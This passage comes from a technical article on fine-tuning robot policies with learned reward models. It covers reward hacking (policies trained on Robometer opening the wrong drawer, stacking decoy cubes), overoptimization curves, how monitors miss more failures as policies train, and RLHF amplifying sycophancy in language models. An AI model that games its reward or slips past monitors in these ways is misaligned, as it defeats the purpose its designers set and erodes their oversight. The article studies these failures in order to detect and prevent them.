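| New container | 62% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| New object and plate positions | 57% | 81% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose for the robot | 34% | 80% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 29% | 75% | 37% | 79% |

PPO had the higher success rate throughout, but it already led by 16 points under training conditions. (This gap appears in the paper's detailed results, although its text calls the two methods comparable there.) A better measure of generalization is how much of its training-condition success rate each method kept when conditions changed. By that measure, PPO helped most when the robot or the object was in an unexpected place. It also helped with new objects and new wording, but made little difference to changes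 in appearance or to new containers.

The likely reason is that the demonstrations, which a motion-planning program generated, were nearly faultless and so didn't teach recovery, while the robot trained with PPO missed grasps during practice and learned to try again. When the object moved, the imitation policy often carried on as if it hadn't, and it sometimes kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Practice didn't include unfamiliar textures, so PPO was unlikely to teach the policy to ignore them.

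Human demonstrations vary more than a motion planner's, so using them might shrink the gap. The study also covered only one kind of task and no physical robots. A team that expects objects to be in unusual places has good reason to try reinforcement fine-tuning, but one that expects different lighting should probably vary the lighting in training, whichever method it uses.

### Three places to practise

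| Place | Rewards available | Errors a policy could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot | Human labels, reward models, any sensors fitted | Blind spots of the rater, camera or sensor |
| Conventional simulator | Code that reads exact positions and contact forces | Wrong physics, and harms that the simulator leaves out |
| Learned world model | Scores for predicted video | Predictions that wouldn't come true, plus the scorer's blind spots |

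A robot that practices in the real world can't exploit errors in a simulator's physics. USC's *From Generalists to Specialists* argues for this kind of practice but lists learning a reward function among the main obstacles.

In a simulator, measurement is easy but the physics may be wrong. If the simulated friction is too high, the robot might learn to drag the drawer open with a fingertip resting on the front, but the fingertip would slip in a real kitchen. The reward code would correctly report that the simulated drawer had opened.

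A learned world model is a neural network that takes an image and a planned movement and predicts what the camera will see next. Researchers at Princeton's IROM Lab argue that such models can capture the complicated contact between objects that hand-built simulators struggle with, and that they improve with more data. But they can be slow, and *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Paxton, 2026) describes training entirely inside a powerful world model as often impractical for this reason. It presents a method that pairs a large model with a small, fast approximation.

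### Practice inside predicted video

In VLA-RFT, Li and colleagues trained a small world model, with 138 million parameters, on recordings from the LIBERO benchmark. Fine-tuning then worked like this:

1. The policy receives a recorded image and instruction and proposes several short sequences of movements.
2. The world model predicts a video for each sequence, and another for the movements that the expert made from the same starting point.
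3. A program compares each video with the expert's, using both pixel differences and a measure of how similar the images look. A smaller difference means a higher reward.
4. GRPO makes the sequences with above-average rewards more likely.

After 400 updates of reinforcement fine-tuning, average success on LIBERO rose from 86.6 to 91.1 percent. (The paper's text gives 91.3.) The starting policy had already had 150,000 updates of imitation training, although the two kinds of update don't take the same amount of compute. When the researchers shifted the target by up to 5 centimetres, fine-tuning raised success from 44.8 to 51.5 percent. With the largest shifts to the objects, target and robot combined, it raised success only from 34 to 37 percent.

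Comparing the predicted video with the real recording, rather than with the world model's video of the expert's movements, gave a smaller gain, probably because the reward then also penalised the world model's blur and errors. Rewarding movements for being close to the expert's, without a world model, added only 1.1 points.

The policy has little opportunity to hack this reward with a strange new strategy, because anything that looks different from the expert scores badly. A faster or gentler way to open the drawer would score badly for the same reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations still limits the policy.

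A policy can also look like the expert and still fail the task. A gripper that misses a spoon by a centimetre changes few pixels, and a world model trained on successful recordings may predict that the spoon comes up anyway. Li and colleagues suggest using a learned reward model in future, which could let the policy improve on the expert. But the policy could then exploit errors in both the world model and the reward model, by finding movements that would fail in reality but whose predicted video earns a high score.

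### The case for simulators and the case for reality

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder (2026) argues that robotics will follow the path of language models. Imitation gave those models broad ability but left them unreliable. Their output presented guesses as fact, and later output built on earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning reduced these errors by scoring whole attempts on the final answer, and it now uses most of their training compute. Robot policies are also unreliable, and Vedder considers it unrealistic for people to correct them by hand on every new task. He is highly confident that the solution is "real to (traditional) sim to real", which means building a conventional simulation of a real scene, training the policy in it, and moving the policy back to the robot.

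Companies are starting to build tools for this. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026) announced that SceniX, a robotics and simulation company, had joined World Labs. SceniX turns one physical task into many adjustable simulated versions, which lets a team test rare situations without wearing out its hardware. World Labs has a commercial interest in the approach.

The comparison with language models is a good reason to score outcomes but a weaker reason to score them in a simulator, because a program can check a maths answer exactly, while a simulated drawer only approximates a real one. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes how the company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and reported that the policy worked on the real robot without changes. He adds that the approach works less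 well for many other tasks.

Manipulation is often harder to simulate than walking. In Amin and colleagues' tests, cardboard sheets bent and stuck together, clothes crumpled, and coffee could spill. Their results show that robots can improve at such jobs through real-world practice, without a simulator. Researchers at USC argue that robots should keep improving during deployment, because even small changes to a room or a task can make a general policy unreliable.

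However, Vedder's concern about human effort also applies to real practice, at least until robots can reset and score their own attempts reliably.

For now, the choice should depend on the task and on what the reward has to measure. Simulation is a good starting point for rigid objects and for harms that a camera can't see, such as excessive force. Real practice is better for cloth, liquids and sticky cardboard. A team can combine the two by training mostly in simulation and finishing with a few hundred real attempts, which would expose a trick like the fingertip on the drawer.

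Limiting how far the policy may move matters more when it practices in simulation, because it can make many more attempts. A flaw that appears once in 100,000 attempts will probably never come up in 600 real rollouts, but it would come up about ten times in a million simulated ones, and training would make it a little more likely each time.

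## Test the reward before training on it

A designer can test a reward before training by using it to score rollouts from the current policy. The usual test is accuracy, meaning whether successful rollouts score higher than failed ones, but a reward can pass this test and still train a robot to open the wrong drawer.

### Which rewards a policy can hack

Suppose people care about one reward, the true reward, but training uses another, the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π', for which

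J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π') and J_true(π) > J_true(π')

A proxy reward is hackable if training the robot from some policy π to another policy π' would raise the average return J measured by the proxy but make the robot worse at the intended task. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rewards below are for cleaning each room, in that order.

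| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The proxy never reverses a true preference |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | It prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Two rooms are always worth more than one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | It prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

These answers assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random, the first row becomes hackable too. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. One that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise does nothing, has a true return and a proxy return of 0.5, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

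Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. When a policy can vary its action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a return adds up the reward for each action in each situation, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, so two genuinely different rewards will rank some small change in behaviour differently. Restricting the policies to those that already score well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, however, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

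The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A video model that scores a whole rollout of a moving arm doesn't fit those assumptions exactly. The researchers also acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. The theorem is a good reason to expect any practical reward to be hackable, but it doesn't predict whether a policy will hack the reward in a particular training run.

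*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hackability that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one.

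### Why a small average error is not enough

Fluri and colleagues (2025), cited in Luo and colleagues' *CriticHack*, found that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the gap between the trained policy's true return and the best available return.

A reward model with a low average error can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a policy opens the drawer gently in 60 percent of rollouts, never gets a grip in 39 percent, and yanks the drawer in 1 percent. The true reward is 1 for a gentle opening and 0 for the other two outcomes. The reward model gives the gentle opening 0.9, the failed grip 0 and the yank 1, so its average error is only 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.07. But the policy that scores highest under this model yanks the drawer every time, so its true return is 0 and its regret is 1. The average error gives the yank a weight of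 1 percent because that is how often the old policy does it, but training changes how often it happens.

### Success and wrong-drawer openings rise together

*CriticHack* measured this kind of damage by training policies on visual reward models and counting outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward models can't see. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Each rollout fell into one of three classes:

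- **Success:** the middle drawer opens at least 54 millimetres.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the middle drawer doesn't, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further.
- **Other failure:** anything else.

Luo and colleagues started from a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations of this task. They used PPO to fine-tune the entire part of the policy that produces movements, over 40 rounds of 126 rollouts each. The reward was Robometer's estimate, from eight video frames, of whether the task was complete at the end. In the control runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of the required 54 millimetres. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

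The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

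The control's 1.6-point rise in wrong-object failures could easily be chance. Robometer's rise is unlikely to be chance, because these failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five of its training runs, and three more runs with each reward confirmed the difference. Everything except the reward was the same, so the reward caused the difference.

A team that tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17 to 27 percent and continued training. But whether the policy improved depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success scores 1 and an ordinary failure 0, the training helped only if the penalty for a wrong-object failure is less than 0.94 (10.2 / 10.9). The penalty may be that low for a drawer of tea towels. For a robot fetching medicine, it would be much higher, and the fine-tuned policy would be worse than the original.

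The extra wrong-object failures mostly replaced other kinds of failure rather than successes. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and cabinet layout, and compared each test rollout before and after training. Across five runs, 189 other failures and only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Meanwhile, 302 other failures and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

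The effect also appeared on a physical Franka arm facing a matching cabinet, with no further training. In 120 trials each, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 percent for the starting policy to 24.2 percent for the policies trained on Robometer, compared with 10.0 percent for the control. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent for the Robometer policies and 20.0 percent for the control. The gap in wrong-object failures between the Robometer policies and the control is unlikely to be chance, but it could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

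### How accuracy hid the fault

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups, here successes and failures. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 for successes against all failures. Against wrong-object failures alone, it had 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

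AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other)

Here λ is the fraction of failures that are wrong-object failures. Of the 424 failures in the 512 rollouts, 72 were of this kind, so λ is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the others, so its AUROC against all failures was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Because λ is small, the overall AUROC barely depends on the wrong-object failures. If Robometer had ranked every one of them above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened in the second layout, where the overall AUROC was 0.813 but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, which means Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer higher than the right one.

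To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 rollouts with different instructions. The table gives the average score.

| Instruction | Rollouts that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer can distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but its scores don't reliably reflect which drawer the instruction names. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one. RoboReward 8B made the same error.

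Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but that doesn't necessarily prevent this. A model can easily reject a video of someone folding a towel under the instruction "open the drawer" without knowing which drawer is meant. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about synthetic failures. Swapping the instruction teaches a model to distinguish tasks, but when a robot puts an object in the wrong place, the instruction stays the same and only one relation in the scene changes. We can expect a model to reject only the kinds of failure its training examples cover, unless it connects the words to the right objects in some other way.

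### Which outcomes grow

The KL solution multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(reward/β). Grouping the rollouts by outcome gives:

new share = old share × (average of exp(reward/β) in the class) / (average of exp(reward/β) over all rollouts)

When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly and the rule is simpler. A class grows if its average reward is above the average over all rollouts, and shrinks if it is below.

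For the drawer policy, the overall average was 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures were both well above it:

| Outcome | Starting share | Average reward | exp(reward/0.5) | New share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

This is only an illustration, because it uses a hand-picked β and assigns every rollout in a class the class's average reward. The trained policies ended at about 27, 25 and 48 percent.

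Luo and colleagues did a more careful version of the calculation, reweighting the 512 rollouts individually and choosing β to match the rise in reward during training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predictions may have been too low because the calculation only accounts for changes in how often the robot does things it already did, while real training also creates new behaviour.

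A wrong-object failure can therefore spread if it outscores the average, even when it scores lower than a success. A weak policy has a low average because most of its rollouts achieve nothing. If the policy had started with 80 percent successes and 10 percent of each kind of failure, with the same scores, the average would have been 0.59. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, could not have spread much. The risk is probably greatest for teams fine-tuning a policy that mostly fails.

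Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the same rule for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how often the model already agrees, and is zero if it never does.

Strong optimisation can do more damage. In another set of experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it, much as DSRL steers a diffusion policy. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 rollouts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Freezing the weights didn't prevent this, because the policy could already open the wrong drawer.

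### Predicting the result with two cubes

Luo and colleagues wrote down predictions for a second task before training, because an explanation that predicts a result is more convincing than one that fits it afterwards. A simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. In half of the demonstrations, the decoy was stacked instead, and the resulting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. A decoy stack therefore replaced a correct one, so the relevant comparison was with correct stacks rather than with the average of all rollouts.

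When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer's average scores were:

| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Robometer slightly preferred the correct cube in either position, but it preferred the second position by much more. This led to different predictions for three placements:

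- **Target first, near-red decoy second.** The decoy stack scores 0.67 and the correct stack 0.55, so decoy stacks should increase. They rose from 20 to 69 percent.
- **Target second, near-red decoy first.** The correct stack now scores 0.73 and the decoy 0.52, so decoy stacks should not increase. They fell from 18 percent to 0.
- **Target first, with a near-red decoy in some rollouts and a blue one in others.** Robometer gave blue decoy stacks very low scores. Averaged over both colours, the target's position earned more, so decoy stacks should again not increase. They fell from 18 percent to 0.

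Success reached 84 to 88 percent in the two placements where decoy stacks disappeared. All three predictions were correct, which is strong evidence for the rule, at least on this task. Adding rollouts with an obviously different decoy may also be an easy precaution. The first and third placements used the same reward model, and adding these rollouts was enough to stop the policy from learning the wrong choice.

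### A four-step check

The rule only needs rollouts from the policy before fine-tuning, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test:

1. Run the starting policy on a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward that training would use.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with. On the drawer task those are all rollouts. On the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

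The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, while one training run took 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels. On a real robot, a person who needs ten seconds per video could label 512 rollouts in about an hour and a half, compared with 14 hours for a full training run. Luo and colleagues also scored videos of the starting policy's 120 trials on the Franka arm. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, while the average across all trials was 0.10, so the check would have rejected Robometer on real footage too.

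The test predicted correctly in all nine studies that used it, and seven of those predictions were made before training. The reward failed the test in five studies, and in each of them wrong-object failures rose more than under the control. In the four studies where the reward passed, these failures rose no more than under the control. This is a good record, but the nine studies cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent studies would be.

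Choosing the right comparison in step 4 takes some knowledge of the policy. In the second cube placement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the average for all rollouts was 0.34, yet training eliminated the decoy stacks. If the researchers had compared these two scores, they would have rejected a reward that worked. One way to find out which behaviors compete with each other is to swap the objects and see whether the policy still goes to the same place.

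Averages can also hide a few very high scores, which Shapira and colleagues warn about in their own setting. Suppose nine out of ten wrong-object failures on the drawer task scored 0 and the tenth scored 1. Their average would be 0.1, and the reward would pass. These failures' share of rollouts would fall slightly at β = 0.5, from 14 to 13 percent, but rise to 74 percent at β = 0.1. A designer who plans to train at a low β should therefore check the highest-scoring rollouts as well as the averages. In the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest, out of nearly 21,000, were wrong-object failures.

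The check also can't detect a failure that nobody has named or that the starting policy hasn't yet produced. If the robot yanks the drawer in 1 percent of rollouts, a sample of 120 rollouts has a 30 percent chance of containing no yanks. The list of unwanted ways to meet the success criterion can supply classes to label, and deliberately demonstrating a rare one would at least show how the reward scores it.

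### Repairing the reward

If a reward fails the check, training on it less is a poor fix. In the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points after 10 rounds. After 40 rounds, failures had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. Stopping at 10 rounds would have avoided most of the added failures but also given up most of the gain in success.

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated rollout, a program re-renders the eight frames that Robometer would score, with every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new frames show both drawers shut, so the rollout looks like a failure.

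This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes kept a score of 0.61. The repaired reward passed the check, and training on it worked about as well as training on the simulator's measurement:

| Test | Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drawer, change in points | Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
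| | Re-rendered | +14.1 | +1.9 |
| Franka drawer, final rate | Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| | Re-rendered | 18.3% | 10.8% |

In the cube placement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69 percent, policies trained on the re-rendered reward made no decoy stacks in 384 test rollouts, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back didn't help, so the benefit came from resetting them.

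A simpler rule gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer openings, the robot had also nudged another drawer by more than that. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering removes misplaced credit, but it also hides damage to objects the instruction doesn't name. If the robot knocks a mug off the counter while opening the right drawer, the new frames show the mug back in its place. A designer who cares about the mug therefore needs a separate penalty for hitting it. Re-rendering also requires a simulator that can reset objects and render the scene again, so a team that practises only on a real robot can't use it directly.

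Such a team could train a success classifier on its own labelled rollouts. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 drawer rollouts and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. In the second layout, success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures didn't increase. The classifier alone did equally well, so using Robometer's score brought no measurable benefit once the labels were available.

### When accuracy does predict performance

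These results can be reconciled with RoboReward's finding that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues measured only success, and Robometer also raised success on the drawer task. The damage appeared in a different class of outcome, which a success rate doesn't count separately. The correlation is also weak evidence for choosing between two good reward models.

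Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) tested that harder choice on a real robot in *The Right Kind of Wrong*. They trained policies on three tasks using the original Robometer and four versions fine-tuned on different kinds of recorded failure. They also measured how well each reward model scored 250 labelled rollouts from other policies. Across the 15 combinations of reward and task, the trained policy's success had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked rollouts and 0.24 with how well it detected success. Neither correlation was statistically significant. With only 15 combinations, a fairly strong relationship is still possible, and differences in difficulty between the tasks may have obscured it.

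The accuracy test caught the one clearly broken reward. On a cup-stacking task, the original Robometer gave about 0.5 for progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training with it cut the policy's success rate from 45 to 5 percent, even though the reward also included a human success label. Scoring a few opening frames would have revealed the fault in minutes.

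The accuracy a reward model needs also depends on its use. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 real-robot videos and found that the best could rank complete rollouts well enough to select or filter data. But during a rollout, their scores tracked how far into the attempt the robot was more closely than what it had achieved. Filtering uses each score once, on an existing rollout, whereas training keeps changing the policy to raise the score. An error that hardly matters in filtering can therefore come to dominate training. It makes sense to discard inaccurate reward models first, then run the four-step check on the one that training will use.

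Better training data may eventually make the repair unnecessary. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on failures that apply the right action to the wrong object. Such examples could be easy to collect. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on five or ten recordings per task, and average policy success rose from 40 percent with the original model to between 60 and 73 percent. Videos of a person deliberately failing by hand were competitive with failures recorded on the robot. More data did not always help, since fine-tuning on 20 policy rollouts per task made the reward model less accurate than the original. The study did not include videos of a person opening the wrong drawer, so it is unclear whether a few such videos would teach Robometer to tell "middle" from "top". Rescoring the starting policy's rollouts with the fine-tuned model would test this without training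 a policy.

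## Watch the training and judge the finished policy

A reward that passes a test on the starting policy's rollouts can still fail later, because training produces behaviour that those rollouts don't contain. A team therefore needs to check the policy throughout training, and then judge the finished policy by something other than the reward.

### What to record

After every round or two, run the current policy from a fixed set of starting conditions and record:

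- **The reward**, averaged over the rollouts.
- **An independent measure of the intent.** In a simulator, this can be code that reads the drawers' positions. On a real robot, it can be a sensor on the drawer or a person's labels for a random sample of rollouts.
- **Counts of each kind of failure**, such as wrong drawers, spills, collisions and timeouts.
- **The KL distance from the reference policy**, which shows how much the behaviour has changed.

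A random sample of rollouts can miss rare failures, so it also helps to watch the highest-reward rollouts, where reward hacking is most likely to show up.

An evaluation should count unwanted events separately, including those in successful rollouts. In the drawer experiments where rising success hid wrong-object failures, Luo and colleagues also counted every rollout in which the robot opened the upper drawer, even if the rollout succeeded. That share rose by 15.7 percentage points. Wrong-object failures accounted for 10.9 points of the increase, and successes in which the robot opened both drawers accounted for the other 4.8. Successes in which the robot left the upper drawer alone rose by only about 5.4 points, compared with 10.5 when the reward was the simulator's own measurement.

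KL distance measures how much the policy has changed, but not whether the change is good. In the earlier example with three kinds of drawer rollout, the distance was 0.20 at β = 50 and 1.35 at β = 5, where the robot mostly yanked. A policy that always opened the drawer gently would have a distance of 0.51, so by this measure the best possible policy would look more suspicious than the one at β = 50.

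### When the reward rises and the results get worse

The classic sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

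R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, and α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β isn't the KL penalty). The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). A policy at twice the peak's KL distance keeps 92 percent of the peak gain, one at four times keeps 61 percent, and one at 7.4 times keeps none. A small overshoot therefore loses little of the gain, provided someone notices it before it grows.

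A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that different training methods increase KL distance at very different rates, so a safe distance for one method may not be safe for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem, with a curve of the same form, in methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model and train directly on preferences.

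These experiments show a robotics team what pattern to look for, but not where the peak will be. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward and the KL distance can both look normal past the peak, so only a separate evaluation would reveal the decline.

The decline can also be sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks. The true reward fell under five of the flawed rewards, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly.

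In one traffic task, the true goal was short commutes, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, while larger ones learned to stop it from merging, which can earn more reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If the merge slows everyone to 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If the waiting car never moves and the others continue at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the waiting car never completes its commute.

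Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring their distance from a trusted one. Every detector they tested had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task, barely better than guessing. More capable policies don't always do worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, but recent robot experiments show similar gaps between reward and results. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

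Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, ran a broader test on 40 simulated and real tasks. For each reward model, they compared the progress it predicted with the robot's actual success. They call it reward hacking when predicted progress is high but actual success is low, and a weak signal when both are low. More training might help with a weak signal but will usually make reward hacking worse.

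The robot reached 50 percent success on seven tasks when GPT-5 supplied the reward, five with Gemini, and 24 with SOLE-R1, the researchers' own model. Failures with GPT-5 and Gemini came mainly from reward hacking, while those with SOLE-R1 came more often from weak reward signals. Training SOLE-R1 only on expert recordings made hacking substantially more common. The robots started with random movements, so these results probably overstate the danger for a policy that already works some of the time. The real-robot tests also used one training run each, and newer general-purpose models may do better.

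### Why the scorer shouldn't be the only monitor

A reward model can also monitor a working robot and flag failures. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer this way on 100 real-robot attempts at seven tasks. Thirty attempts succeeded and 70 failed. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped early. Robometer flagged attempts when its progress predictions were inconsistent over time. Its average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward-4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. Robometer's scores ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana.

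F1 usually combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. By that definition, flagging all 100 attempts would have scored 0.82. However, another model, VLAC, scored only 0.16 even though the paper reports that it flagged too many attempts, so the paper seems to calculate F1 differently. Robometer's 0.81 is good compared with the alternatives, but it doesn't mean that Robometer catches 81 percent of failures.

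The test also used attempts from policies that hadn't trained on Robometer's scores. If Robometer had supplied the reward, training would have favoured any failures it scored highly, and Robometer would probably miss those same failures when used as a monitor. A robot that smoothly opens the wrong drawer may show no inconsistency for Robometer to flag. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's success detector reported success in 89 percent of wrong-object failures but only 73 percent of actual successes.

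A monitor can miss a larger share of failures even when the policy isn't exploiting it. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a cube in a tray, using only the simulator's labels. A vision-language model judged the final image of each attempt but played no part in the training. They focused on "hovers", failures in which the gripper never lets go of the cube.

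| | No training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers per 1,000 attempts | 159 | 18 |
| Hovers the model passed as successes, per 1,000 attempts | 50 | 9 |
| Share of hovers passed | 31% | 50% |

Training removed most of the hovers, but in a larger share of those that remained, the cube was low enough for the tray's rim to hide the gap beneath it. In a separate test, the model passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim as successes, and none of 160 above it. The policy was a simple scripted controller, and part of the change came from how the researchers refitted it, so the numbers may not apply to a VLA. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a monitor's miss rate can change as the policy is trained. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both missed failures per attempt and the share of failures missed.

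But Wu and colleagues found that their reward models separated successes from failures better on rollouts from policies trained by reinforcement learning than on rollouts from policies trained by imitation. For progress scores, AUROC was 0.950 on the reinforcement learning rollouts and 0.874 on the imitation rollouts.

A second monitor helps most if it uses different evidence from the first. For the hovering cube, a sensor that measures the gripper's opening would help more than another model looking at the same image. For the drawer, a cheap switch on each drawer would be enough. Replacing Robometer with RoboReward wouldn't help, because both made the same mistake about which drawer the instruction referred to.

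### What 20 trials can show

In the earlier bowl test, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the one trained with RoboReward in 11. To see how uncertain these rates are, we can calculate a Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, this one gives a sensible interval when every trial succeeds.

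| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 55 of 100 | 55% | 45% to 64% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |

The overlap between the intervals for 11 and 17 successes doesn't prove that the policies are equally good. If they were, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The result favours Robometer but isn't conclusive. The same success rates over 100 trials per policy would be convincing.

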